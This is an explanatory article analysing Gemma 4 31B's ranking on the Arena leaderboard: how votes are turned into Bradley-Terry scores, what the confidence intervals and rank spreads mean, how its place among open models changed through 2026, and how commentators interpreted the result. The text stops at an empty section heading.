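# Gemma 4 31B's third place among open models on the Arena leaderboard

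## What was ranked, and how the Arena ranks models

Gemma 4 31B is a language model that Google DeepMind released on 2 April 2026. It is an open model, so anyone can download its trained weights and run them. In its announcement post, *Gemma 4*, Google reported that the 31B ranked third among the world's open models on the text leaderboard of Arena, a public website where people vote between two anonymous answers to the same prompt. The two open models above it were GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with about 24 times as many parameters, and Kimi K2.5 Thinking, from Moonshot AI, with about 32 times as many. The slightly smaller Gemma 4 26B-A4B ranked sixth. Google wrote that Gemma 4 "outcompetes models 20x its size" on this leaderboard.

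### The model and its parameters

Google DeepMind launched Gemma 4 in four sizes: E2B and E4B for phones and other small devices, and 26B-A4B and 31B for laptops, workstations and servers. It later added a 12B model. All five use the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence that allows commercial use. Raschka points out in *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* that Gemma 3 came under Google's own custom terms.

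The 31B takes text and images as input and writes text. It also has a thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before it answers. Users can switch this mode on or off, and the model can behave quite differently in each case, so it matters which version people voted on. A chart on Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemma 4*, plots Arena scores against model size and labels the two ranked models "gemma-4-31B-thinking" and "gemma-4-26B-A4B-thinking". Arena lists both without the "-thinking" suffix. Going by Google's labels, the 31B ranked third with thinking switched on.

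A downloaded copy of a model can also behave differently from the one ranked on the leaderboard. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Gemma 4*, tried the models on release day and found that a 31B file converted for the desktop program LM Studio printed dashes in a loop for every prompt, while the copy on Google's servers worked. The fault presumably lay in the conversion or the program, and it did not affect the votes.

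"31B" stands for 31 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It produces each new token by passing the text so far through a stack of layers that do arithmetic with the parameters. Gemma 4 31B is a dense model, which means it uses every parameter for every token. Google DeepMind's model card gives the exact count as 30.7 billion parameters in 60 layers, plus roughly 0.55 billion in the component that encodes images.

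A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model divides part of the network into many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, the router picks 8 of 128 experts, and every token also passes through one shared expert. The model stores 25.2 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion of them, about 15%, for any one token. The "A4B" in its name stands for these roughly 4 billion active parameters. The two Gemma models are close in total size, but the 31B uses about eight times as many parameters per token. GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 Thinking are also MoE models, so the multiples of 24 and 32 apply only to total parameters.

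### From a vote to a score

Arena began in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became a company named LMArena, which has since shortened its name to Arena. The paper *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the original method, most of which is still in use.

Visitors to the Arena write their own prompts. Two models answer each prompt side by side, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation with both before voting that A is better, that B is better, that they tie, or that neither is good. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) notes that the platform, not the visitor, picks the pair, and that a blind vote cannot be based on a model's reputation. In another mode, visitors choose two models by name, but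 those votes do not count towards the leaderboard, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

Most of these exchanges are short. Chiang and colleagues analysed about 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users and found that conversations averaged 1.3 turns and 77% were in English.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes how Arena filters out some votes before it ranks models. One filter thins out prompts that many people submit in identical form, which removes around 10% of votes. Another drops conversations in which the user tried to make a model reveal its identity, which removes less than 4% of votes. Since September 2025, Arena has also removed votes from users whose voting pattern looks arbitrary.

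The remaining votes go into a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each language model a single number, its strength, and assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the difference between their strengths. The Arena fits these strengths by logistic regression, which finds the values that make the observed votes most probable.

If voters prefer model A to model B at odds of 2 to 1, and B to C at odds of 3 to 1, the Bradley-Terry model implies that they would prefer A to C at 6 to 1, even if A and C have never been compared. This is how a single list can rank hundreds of models when many of the possible pairs have rarely been compared. It is a strong assumption that preferences combine this way, since a model could do well against one rival and badly against another of the same overall strength.

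People often call the result an Elo score, after the chess rating system, and so does Google. An Elo rating changes a little after every game, which suits human players, who improve and decline. Arena used Elo at first, but switched to Bradley-Terry because Arena has the complete record of battles and most of the models do not change. Arena also shows some models more often than others, especially new ones, so it gives less weight to battles between models that are paired more often. LMArena published the code, so outsiders can rerun the calculation on the votes it releases.

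On 12 May 2026, about six weeks after the Gemma 4 launch, Arena also began counting votes from battles that started as direct-chat sessions, in which a visitor talks to one model. It had been converting 10% of these sessions into battles between two randomly chosen models. The converted conversations run longer and lean towards harder prompts and coding. Arena found that voters in them favoured the left-hand answer and models from the same company as the model used earlier in the conversation, so it added a correction for each effect. It also planned to add votes of this kind from March onwards. Scores from April 2026 and the following autumn are therefore based on somewhat different mixtures of votes.

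### Intervals, ranks and the open-model filter

Because the number of votes is limited, every score is partly luck. Arena shows a 95% confidence interval beside each one, such as ±8 points. Until July 2025 it calculated the interval by resampling the votes many times and measuring how much the scores moved. It now uses a formula that gives nearly the same answer with far less computation. Chiang and colleagues chose an error estimate that stays valid in large samples even where the Bradley-Terry assumption is wrong. The estimate covers only chance variation in the votes, not other problems such as an unusual mix of voters.

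More votes narrow the interval, with diminishing returns. On Arena's board of 18 November 2026, models with about 4,000 votes typically had an interval of ±10, models with about 15,000 had ±6, and models with about 70,000 had ±3 or ±4.

Arena lists two kinds of rank next to each score. It defines the raw rank as the model's position when all models are sorted by score, with no ties. The rank spread is the range of positions the model could plausibly hold, given the intervals around all the models' scores. The best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above the model's own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval extends above the bottom of the model's own.

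Suppose three models score 1460, 1455 and 1440, each ±4. The leader's true score could be anywhere from 1456 to 1464, and the second model's anywhere from 1451 to 1459. The second model has a raw rank of 2, but because its range overlaps the leader's, its spread is 1 to 2. The third model reaches 1444 at most, which is below both other ranges, so its spread is 3. Two models whose spreads overlap count as tied.

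Google got "#3" by removing the closed models from the leaderboard and counting again, which can change a model's rank considerably. In a table for 19 June 2026 in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the highest open model, GLM 5.1, is 15th on the full leaderboard. The filtered list also counts entries, not companies. In the June table, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek holds two places with one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, listed once with thinking and once without.

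### What a gap in scores means

Only differences between Arena scores carry meaning. Adding 100 points to every model would leave every prediction unchanged. Arena rescales the fitted strengths, with a factor of 400 and 1,000 added, to bring them into the range of chess ratings, and calls the step "purely cosmetic". On the chess scale, the chance that a voter prefers A to B is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score B − score A) / 400))

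Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a matchup. A 200-point lead gives the higher-scoring model a chance of about 76%, an example worked out in the University at Buffalo's notes on chess ratings. A 400-point lead gives it odds of 10 to 1.

The gaps that matter for Gemma 4 are much smaller. In Google's launch chart, GLM-5 led the 31B by 5 points. Ten to the power of −5/400 is about 0.972, and 1 divided by 1.972 is 0.507, so voters should prefer GLM-5 about 51% of the time. In the technical report's June table, Claude Fable 5, a closed model from Anthropic that led the whole board, was 57 points above the 31B. The same formula gives Claude Fable 5 a 58% chance of being preferred. The 31B was 85 points above Gemma 3 27B, the nearest model in size from the previous generation, which gives the 31B a 62% chance.

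| Lead in points | 10^(−lead/400) | Chance that a voter prefers the higher model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.972 | about 51% |
| 57 | 0.720 | 58% |
| 85 | 0.613 | 62% |

Even when it trails by 85 points, the older model gets 38 of every 100 votes. The fit counts a tie as somewhere between a win and a loss, so these percentages are better read as shares of the vote than as counts of outright wins.

Small leads also take many votes to establish. If two models 5 points apart met only each other, it would take more than 18,000 decisive votes to shrink the usual 95% margin of error to the size of the lead. Arena does somewhat better in practice because its ratings also use battles against other models, but a gap of a few points between two open models is still close to the smallest the method can detect.

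### Style control

Voters may prefer a long reply with headings, bold type and bulleted lists to a terse one that is just as correct. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, introduced a correction that Arena calls style control. It adjusts for the length of the answer and the number of headings, bold passages and lists.

The same regression corrects for length and formatting by estimating, alongside each model's strength, how much an advantage in either adds to the chance of winning, whichever model has it. A model's strength then reflects only what these features do not explain. The length difference is divided by the combined length of the two answers, so a gap of 20 tokens gives about 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens (20/1020), but about 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20 tokens (20/60).

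When Li and colleagues first applied this adjustment, the rankings changed noticeably. Two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had by far the largest effect. The developers acknowledge that the method is limited because it relies on observed votes rather than an experiment. If an answer is long because it contains a useful explanation, the regression may attribute to length some of what voters liked about the content.

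Style control now appears to be the default on the text leaderboard. When Arena decided in August 2025 to rank models without it on the search leaderboard, it presented this as an exception, because style seemed to work differently there than in ordinary chat. If style control is the default for text, the published scores of Gemma 4 and its rivals already include the correction, and a preference for long or heavily formatted answers is not enough by itself to explain the third place.

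### How a model has a score on release day

Google dated its Arena chart 1 April 2026, a day before it released the models, so voting must have begun before the public could download them. Arena added the 31B and the 26B-A4B to the text leaderboard on 2 April.

Arena's policy, set out in the 30 April 2026 version of its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, lets developers submit unreleased models under anonymous labels. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes, continues until the score settles, and shares the result privately with the developer. A score based on about 1,000 votes is still imprecise. On the November 2026 board, a model with 819 votes had an interval of ±21, and one with 2,157 votes had ±12. Before the launch, a news item, *Google's Gemma 4 Spotted Testing on Arena*, reported that a model codenamed "significant-otter" was answering prompts on the site and identified itself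 as Gemma 4 when asked. The item is a weak source because it also announced a 120B version that was not part of the launch, but the codename's appearance fits the dates.

Developers may test several variants of a model on the Arena before releasing one, and if they pick the variant with the best score, part of that score is likely to be luck. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, a 2025 reply to outside criticism of its pre-release testing, argued that the resulting bias fades quickly as new votes come in. On 18 September 2025, LMArena introduced a "preliminary" tag for the scores of models that were tested anonymously and then released publicly. The tag stays until a model has received enough new votes, a number that Arena's policy does not specify.

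By that rule, Gemma 4 31B's score was preliminary on 2 April and should have carried the tag. It is less certain that the leaderboard displayed the tag. Arena's changelog entry for that day lists the two Gemma models without mentioning one, but its entries for other new models do not mention tags either, so the omission is weak evidence that the tag was missing. Google wrote in its launch post that the 31B was "currently" the third open model in the world, without calling the rank preliminary.

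## Which models stood above and below it, in April 2026 and since

When Google released Gemma 4, the six highest open models on Arena's text leaderboard were, in order, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 Thinking, Gemma 4 31B, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B, almost certainly GLM-4.7 (an older Z.ai model), and Gemma 4 26B-A4B. Only 14 points separated first from sixth, so voters would prefer GLM-5 to Gemma 4 26B-A4B about 52% of the time.

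### The top six at release

The launch chart on Google's product page has scores for five of the six models, but no intervals or vote counts. Copies of the leaderboard from around that time have most of the missing data. CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena*, a copy from March 2026, covers the three large models that were already near the top of the board. *Gemma 4 Is Here*, a post on dodistyo's personal blog, has the intervals for Qwen and the two Gemma models from around release. Its scores for the Gemma models match Google's, which is some reason to trust its intervals too.

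| Place | Model | Google's chart, 1 April | Copies of the leaderboard | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GLM-5 | 1456 | 1455 ± 6 (March) | about 11,000 (March) |
| 2 | Kimi K2.5 Thinking | 1455 | 1453 ± 5 (March) | about 16,000 (March) |
| 3 | Gemma 4 31B | 1451 | 1452 ± 9 (April) | probably 4,000 to 5,000 |
| 4 | Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B | 1450 | 1449 ± 6 (April) | about 10,000 (March) |
| 5 | GLM-4.7 | not named | unknown | unknown |
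| 6 | Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 1442 | 1441 ± 9 (April) | probably 4,000 to 5,000 |

The vote counts for the Gemma models are estimates. In CodeSOTA's copy, models with 4,300 to 5,000 votes had intervals of ±8 or ±9, so a new model at ±9 probably had about as many votes.

Google's chart and the leaderboard differ by a point. The chart, dated 1 April, has the 31B at 1451 and the 26B-A4B at 1442, while a table on the same page, dated 2 April, has them at 1452 and 1441. Scores shift by a point or so as votes come in, and the difference does not change either model's place. A slightly larger shift could have changed the 31B's place, since Qwen had 1452 in March, the same score the 31B had on 2 April.

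dodistyo's list skips from fourth to sixth, but GLM-4.7 must have been fifth. The Japanese bank MUFG published the leaderboard's top 40 as of 8 April, with open and closed models together. Qwen was 33rd and GLM-4.7 was 39th. Two of the models between them, Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro and Meituan's LongCat Flash Chat Exp, come from companies that also release open models, but Arena lists both as proprietary. The 26B-A4B, which Google had in sixth place, was not in the top 40, so it was below GLM-4.7.

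The 31B ranked 27th among all models, open and closed, according to Arena's announcement as reported by the newsletter Latent Space. It was 29th on MUFG's list six days after release. The two ranks are consistent because, according to Arena's changelog, two models that ranked above it joined in those six days, ByteDance's Dola Seed 2.0 Pro on 6 April and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 on 7 April.

### Could the votes tell third place from first or fifth?

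At release, the scores were too close to tell apart. To test whether two scores really differ, one can compare the gap between them with their combined uncertainty, which is the square root of the sum of their squared margins of error. This is smaller than the sum of the margins because both scores are unlikely to be off by their full margin in opposite directions. The method treats the two errors as independent, which is only roughly true of scores from the same regression.

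The table for 19 June in Google DeepMind's technical report gives a clean example, since it has intervals for every model. GLM-5 scored 1457 ± 5 and the 31B scored 1451 ± 8:

- gap: 1457 − 1451 = 6 points
- combined uncertainty: √(5² + 8²) = √89 ≈ 9.4 points

The gap is smaller than the uncertainty, so the votes are compatible with the two models being equal, or with the 31B being slightly better. GLM-5 is still more likely to be the higher of the two, with a probability of about 89% if the errors follow a normal distribution and we start with no view about which model is stronger. That falls short of the usual 95% standard.

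The same calculation works for each of the 31B's neighbours. In the table below, a plus sign means the 31B was ahead. The April scores come from Google's chart, and their intervals come from CodeSOTA and dodistyo. The last column uses Arena's full table from mid-November.

| Compared with | Early April | 19 June | Mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | −5 ± 11 | −6 ± 9 | −5 ± 8 |
| Kimi K2.5 Thinking | −4 ± 10 | +1 ± 9 | +2 ± 8 |
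| Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B | +1 ± 11 | +7 ± 9 | +11 ± 8 |
| GLM-4.7 | unknown | unknown | +11 ± 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | +9 ± 13 | +13 ± 11 | +15 ± 10 |

No known gap in the April column is larger than its uncertainty. GLM-4.7's April score is missing, but it must have been between the 26B-A4B's 1441 and Qwen's 1449, so it was at most 11 points below the 31B. Its interval was ±6 even in November and was probably no narrower in the spring. Combined with the 31B's ±9, that makes the gap uncertain by about 11 points, so the 31B was not clearly ahead of fifth place either.

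Under Arena's rule for rank spreads, the 31B could have been anywhere from first to about sixth among open models, and third was the best single guess. The votes were still enough to show that it belonged in the leading group. On Google's chart, DeepSeek V3.2 Exp Thinking had 1425 and Mistral Large 3 had 1416. These scores were 26 and 35 points below the 31B's, and those gaps are far too large to be due to chance.

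The later votes support Google's ranking somewhat better than the votes available at launch. By mid-November, the 31B's leads over the three models ranked below it in April (Qwen, GLM-4.7 and the 26B-A4B) had all grown larger than their uncertainty, while the two ranked above it, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 Thinking, were still too close to separate from it. The lead over Qwen became clearer mostly because Qwen's score fell from 1450 to 1441.

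### A steady score and a falling rank

The 31B ranked third among open models for only five days. GLM-5.1 joined the leaderboard on 7 April as the top open model, which pushed the 31B down to fourth.

| Date in 2026 | Score | Place among all models | Place among open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 April | 1451–1452 ± 9 | 27th | 3rd |
| 8 April | not given | 29th | 4th |
| 19 June | 1451 ± 8 | 43rd | 8th of those Google listed |
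| Mid-November | 1452 ± 7 | 79th | 16th |
| 18 November | not given | 80th of 422 | not given |
| 22 November | not given | 84th of 427 | 16th to 19th |

More large open models followed GLM-5.1 within weeks. Arena added Kimi K2.6 on 22 April, two entries for DeepSeek V4 Pro on 23 April, and GLM 5.2 on 16 June, three days before the date of Google's table. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro also joined in the spring. Of the seven open entries above the 31B in that table, only GLM-5 had ranked above it at launch.

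Three of the seven were clearly better by the test above. GLM 5.1 led the 31B by 24 points with a combined uncertainty of 10, GLM 5.2 by 20 with an uncertainty of 13, and MiMo V2.5 Pro by 15 with an uncertainty of 9. The leads of Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 and the two DeepSeek entries were within the margin of error, so the 31B's eighth place in June was no more exact than its third place in April. On the same day, the 31B led Kimi K2.5 Thinking, which had been second at the launch, by one point, also within the margin of error.

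The 31B's score stayed at 1451 or 1452 throughout this time. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so a constant score would mean little if other models' scores had drifted, but there is no sign that they did. GLM-5 scored 1456 at Gemma 4's launch and 1457 in November, and the older Gemma 3 27B scored 1365 on both dates.

MUFG's list for 8 April includes the eleven models just below the 31B, from ERNIE 5.0 Preview in 30th place to GPT-5.2 High in 40th. In November all eleven were still below it. The 31B had also passed a few older models that used to be ahead of it, among them Kimi K2.5 Thinking and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. It therefore lost more than 50 places to models that arrived after it.

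### Why the interval stayed wide

By mid-November, seven months after its release, the 31B's interval had narrowed only from ±9 to ±7 because the model had received very few new votes. It had 6,130 votes in total, while GLM-5 had 28,979 and an interval of ±4, and Kimi K2.5 Thinking had 73,820 and an interval of ±3.

An interval shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of votes, so halving it takes about four times as many. If the 31B had between 4,000 and 5,000 votes at release, it gained only 1,000 to 2,000 over the next seven months. Kimi K2.5 Thinking gained almost 58,000 between March and November. Arena evidently showed the 31B rarely after the first weeks. The 26B-A4B had nearly the same total, 6,069 votes, which suggests that Arena treated the two Gemma models alike. Arena does not explain in its changelog why it showed them so rarely.

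More votes might not settle the order at the top. If the 31B had as many votes as Kimi K2.5 Thinking and the same interval of ±3, its combined uncertainty with GLM-5, whose interval is ±4, would be √(3² + 4²) = 5 points, which equals the gap between the 31B and GLM-5.

The steady score is also less impressive than it looks, because the model received few new votes. An Arena score is based on all the votes a model has received, not just recent ones. If the April estimate is right and Arena kept those early votes, about three quarters of the votes behind the November score were already there at launch. Even if the newer votes alone had pointed to a score 20 points lower, the overall score would have dropped by only about 5 points, which is within its interval.

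LMArena defends pre-release testing by arguing that new votes soon remove any lucky advantage. That argument therefore applies only weakly to the 31B, whose score could still include a small advantage of this kind. The figures contain no evidence of one, and a large one is unlikely because the score would then have slipped at least a little by November.

### Its latest place among open models

In mid-November the 31B was 16th among open models, going by the licences in Arena's table. All 15 entries above it came from Chinese companies: five from Z.ai, four from DeepSeek, three from Moonshot, two from Xiaomi and one from Tencent. The count includes Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot offers under its own licences. Without them, the 31B would be 14th.

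Arena called the 31B the highest-ranked American open model shortly after the launch, according to Latent Space. In November, still no open model from outside China ranked above it.

Gemma 4 31B's score has held steady, but the best open model's lead over it has grown from 5 points at launch to 24 in June and then 35. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly summary of the leaderboard, put Kimi K3 (Max) 20th overall with 1487 points, just ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro (Max) with 1485 and GLM 5.3 (Max) with 1482. A 35-point lead means voters would prefer Kimi K3 to the 31B about 55% of the time.

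The 31B's 16th place is uncertain. Arena gives it a rank spread of 60 to 100 among all models, compared with 69 to 95 for Kimi K2.5 Thinking, whose score has a confidence interval less than half as wide. Applying Arena's rule for rank spreads to the open models alone gives a range from 10th to about 20th.

The 31B has since slipped a little further, from 80th of 422 models on Arena's board of 18 November to 84th of 427 on the board of 22 November. One of the newcomers above it in those four days was Claude Fable 5.2, a closed model. Among open models, the 31B was still 16th on 22 November if the other three places also went to closed models, and at lowest 19th if they all went to open ones.

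## Four readings of the ranking

Most of the debate about Gemma 4 31B's ranking took place in the weeks after the model's release, when it was still third or fourth among open models. People disagreed about how to interpret the ranking, though few disputed the number itself.

### A small model that does the work of large ones

Google DeepMind judges the model by its ability per parameter. In the launch post, Google called this "intelligence-per-parameter" and argued that it gives developers frontier-level capabilities on much less hardware. According to Google DeepMind's technical report, the 31B takes up 64 GB in its 16-bit form, which fits on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory. Quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer bits, cuts that to 19.2 GB, small enough for a high-end consumer graphics card.

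The launch chart on Google's product page plots Arena scores against total parameters, and it is most persuasive in comparisons between the 31B and models nearer its size. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 27B, also a dense model, scored 1404, 47 points below the 31B. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with about four times as many parameters as the 31B, scored 1354, 97 points below it. Voters would prefer the 31B to gpt-oss-120b about 64% of the time, and both gaps are far too large to be due to chance.

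Google has made its claim in stronger and weaker forms. The strongest, in the launch post, is that Gemma 4 31B beats models 20 times its size. This is true of some models, such as DeepSeek V3.2 Exp Thinking, which has about 22 times as many parameters, but not of GLM-5 or Kimi K2.5 Thinking.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, made the narrower claim that the Gemma 4 models are "the best open models in the world for their respective sizes," as reported in The Next Web's *Google launches Gemma 4* (2026). That could be true even if every much larger model were better. Google DeepMind wrote in the conclusion of its technical report that human evaluations show Gemma 4 performing "comparably to significantly larger open models". This wording fits the votes best because they do not separate the 31B from the models just above and below it.

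A small model can only catch up with large ones if something other than size has improved. Gemma 4 31B scores 85 Arena points higher than Gemma 3 27B with only slightly more parameters. Raschka compared the two models' published configurations and found that the core design had changed less than the scores. Raschka guesses that better training data and a better training recipe account for much of the improvement, though Google has published no experiment that separates the causes. The thinking mode probably helped too, since Gemma 3 had none.

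Some independent commentators took a similar view. Latent Space described the 31B as tied for the top spot among open models with Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, despite having far fewer total parameters. Willison was more cautious and saw the release as further evidence that small, useful models are one of the busiest areas of research.

### Chat votes flatter it

Salvatore Sanfilippo, the programmer who created the Redis database and posts as antirez, objected to Google's chart within hours in the Hacker News thread *Google releases Gemma 4 open models*. He called it "very misleading" to feature the Arena score as the main benchmark, because the 31B seemed to score below Qwen 3.5 27B on most other tests. The 31B beats that same Qwen model by 47 points on the Arena, so the Arena and the other tests must measure different things.

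Another user in the thread, moffkalast, argued that the Arena is easy to game and that voters approve of whatever looks good without checking the facts. A user called jug had stopped trusting it after Meta's high-scoring Llama 4 entry in 2025 turned out to differ from the model Meta released. jug still thought the Arena measures how friendly and knowledgeable a model seems. On this view, a model with a pleasant manner can rank above a more capable one.

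The critics can also point to evaluators who do not rely on votes. Artificial Analysis, in *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026), gave the 31B 39 points on its Intelligence Index, which combines results from many tests the company runs itself. Qwen 3.5 27B scored 42, Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B scored 45 and Kimi K2.5 scored 47. GLM-4.7, which ranked below the 31B on the Arena, also scored 42.

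Artificial Analysis attributed the 31B's deficit against Qwen 3.5 27B mainly to weaker performance on agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps and uses tools. The 31B also did badly on a test of factual knowledge, a weakness the company associates with small models. Visitors to the Arena would easily miss both problems, since most exchange only a message or two with each model. Artificial Analysis did not draw this conclusion or criticise the Arena. It described the 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B as the state of the art for open models of their size.

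In the same Hacker News thread, a user called nabakin agreed with the critics that Google should not have focused on one metric, but argued that developers can fake results on public benchmarks more easily than Arena votes. Raschka points out that Sanfilippo's comparison is also only a rough one, because the published Gemma and Qwen figures come from each model's own developer. Both objections are weaker against Artificial Analysis's result, because the company tested both models itself.

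A more charitable explanation of the difference is that Gemma is better than Qwen at languages, especially languages other than English, as some Reddit users thought in comments summarised by Latent Space. If they are right, some of the 31B's advantage on the Arena reflects a real skill that coding and science tests hardly measure.

### The giants are smaller than they look

GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 Thinking use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so a reader could accept the votes and still doubt that a small model had caught up with much larger ones. No prominent commentator seems to have made this argument against Gemma's ranking in particular, but the published figures are enough to support it.

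If we measure size by the work done per token, the 31B is about as large as Kimi K2.5 and nearly twice as large as Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B, which ranked just below it at launch. Raschka's *Percent Active Parameters per Token* lists Kimi K2.5 as using 32 billion of its trillion parameters, or 3.2%. GLM-5 uses 40 billion, about 1.3 times as many as the 31B, and the Qwen model uses 17 billion.

Google does not always measure size by total parameters. In its model card, Google DeepMind compares the 26B-A4B by active parameters when it says the model runs "almost as fast as a 4B-parameter model". The names E2B and E4B refer to "effective" parameters, which leave out large lookup tables. Hacker News commenter Analog24 called these names misleading because a computer still has to load the whole model, about 5 billion parameters for the E2B. Google's launch chart, however, uses total parameters, the measure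 that makes the 31B's rivals look largest.

Other writers make the general point without discussing Gemma. The newsletter article *The LLM Parameter Lie* cites DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters but activates 37 billion per token and so "runs like a mid-size model". Artificial Analysis compares models by both total and active parameters. It also estimates how much computation an answer takes from the active parameters and the number of tokens the model writes.

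A Reddit user called ttkciar, quoted by Latent Space, uses a compromise between the two counts. The rule estimates the size of the dense model that would be about as capable as a given MoE model:

equivalent dense size = √(total parameters × active parameters)

For Kimi K2.5, the geometric mean of total and active parameters is √(1,000 × 32) ≈ 179 billion, about six times the size of the 31B. This is only a rule of thumb, but it shows how much the size comparison depends on how parameters are counted.

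Counting only active parameters makes the 31B's third place less surprising, but this argument has two weak points. An MoE model has to keep all its parameters in memory, including inactive ones, so a trillion-parameter model still needs far more hardware than the 31B. The argument also makes the 26B-A4B's sixth place more surprising, because that model has about an eighth as many active parameters as Kimi K2.5.

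### The licence, the cost and the country matter more

InfoQ's *Google Opens Gemma 4 Under Apache 2.0 with Multimodal and Agentic Capabilities* (2026) reported that the open-model community reacted more to the model's usability and new licence than to its raw scores. Techzine called the licence "probably the most remarkable part" of the release.

Google's custom terms for Gemma 3 put some companies off. According to VentureBeat's *Google releases Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0*, lawyers had to interpret the terms' restrictions on "Harmful Use", and this review slowed adoption. Gemma 4's Apache 2.0 license lets anyone modify and redistribute the model, as long as they keep a notice of attribution. The developer Sam Witteveen, quoted by InfoQ, described this as "No strings attached".

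Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, a site for sharing open models, called the change of licence "a huge milestone". According to Slashdot's *Google Announces Gemma 4 Open AI Models, Switches To Apache 2.0 License*, he expected it to help developers use Gemma in more projects. Google made a similar case on its open-source blog, promising developers clear rights and the ability to run the models privately on their own machines.

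The licence mostly removed a disadvantage, since Qwen and Mistral models already came on the same terms. VentureBeat noted, however, that Alibaba had begun to hold back some of its newest Qwen models just as Google was becoming more open. point.free's *Open weights are not open source*, written by someone who had been quantising Gemma 4, objects more generally to the praise for openness, because developers of open models rarely publish the training data and code that others would need to rebuild them from scratch.

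Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, gives the fullest argument that rank is secondary in Interconnects' *Gemma 4 and what makes an open model succeed*. He assesses a new open model by its performance for its size, its country of origin, its licence, how well common software supports it, and how easily developers can adapt it to their own tasks. The last two can take weeks or longer to become clear. Qwen 3.5, for instance, was only starting to work well in open-source reinforcement learning tools a month and a half after its release.

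Lambert thought Gemma 4's scores were solid, but predicted that its success would depend so heavily on ease of use that "a 5-10% swing on benchmarks wouldn't matter at all." Earlier Gemma models had poor software support and performed worse after fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular task. Lambert was "cautiously optimistic" that Gemma 4 would do better. Lambert also considered models of around 30 billion parameters practical for companies because they are capable enough for real work but cheap to run and adapt.

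The price difference is large. On 20 May 2026, LLM Stats' *Model Comparison* (2026) listed the cheapest available prices per million tokens:

| Model | Input | Output | Average at three input tokens per output token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | $0.14 | $0.40 | about $0.21 |
| Kimi K2.5 | $0.60 | $3.00 | $1.20 |

Kimi K2.5 was therefore about six times as expensive on this mix, even though the two models use nearly the same number of parameters per token. The 31B also tends to produce fewer tokens. Artificial Analysis counted 39 million output tokens for the 31B on its index, compared with 98 million for Qwen 3.5 27B and 167 million for GLM-4.7. For a customer who pays by the token, the savings could easily outweigh three points on the index.

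Some of the enthusiasm was about the model being American. The Arena promoted the 31B as the top-ranked American open model, and Ríos (2026), in *Google has released Gemma 4*, wrote that the open-source community finally had something to celebrate "that isn't Chinese". Daily AI News' *Google battles Chinese open-weights models with Gemma 4* presented the release as a domestic alternative for American companies. Latent Space welcomed it because the future of American open models had been in doubt, given departures from the Allen Institute, a research group that makes open models, and uncertainty about OpenAI's gpt-oss.

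These commentators consider the comparison with GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 partly irrelevant because some companies will not use a Chinese model however well it ranks. Lambert lists this as an ordinary business concern, but also launched the ATOM Project, which campaigns for American open models, and so is not a neutral observer. Google has a commercial interest in the same argument, and Google DeepMind's technical report calls provenance and security "paramount" for companies that build on open models.

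By June 2026, people had downloaded Gemma 4 models more than 150 million times, according to Google's *See what 3 builders are making with Gemma 4*. That total covers the whole family, including the small models for phones, and we can't tell from it whether the licence, the price, the country or the ranking attracted users.

### Where the readings part

These readings are partly compatible. Someone who chooses the 31B for its licence can accept any view of its rank, and Hassabis's claim about models of the same size does not depend on how one counts the parameters of the giants. Google's broader claim is in effect a ratio of ability to size. The Arena's critics dispute the ability, and the argument from active parameters disputes the size. The disagreement comes down to four questions:

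- **What do Arena votes measure?** If voters mainly reward a pleasant manner, a high rank is weak evidence that a model can do difficult work.
- **Do other tests agree with the ranking?** A model that matched the giants only in chat would support a much narrower claim than Google's.
- **How should we count size?** Total parameters largely determine how much memory a model needs, while active parameters are a better guide to the computing work per token.
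- **Does one model speak for its class?** Qwen 3.5 27B is also dense and almost as large as the 31B, but it scored far lower on the Arena, so the result may owe more to how Google trained this model than to what small dense models can generally do.

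## Do Arena votes measure ability?

An Arena score measures how often voters prefer a model's answers, and this usually tracks ability. On Arena's board of 22 November 2026, Gemma 2 27B was 302nd, Gemma 3 27B was 211th and Gemma 4 31B was 84th, so each newer generation ranked higher, as expected. But a developer can also raise a score without making a more capable model. It can test many versions and publish the one that got the luckiest score, train on the kinds of questions Arena's visitors ask, or give the model a style that voters like.

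### Choosing the best of many versions

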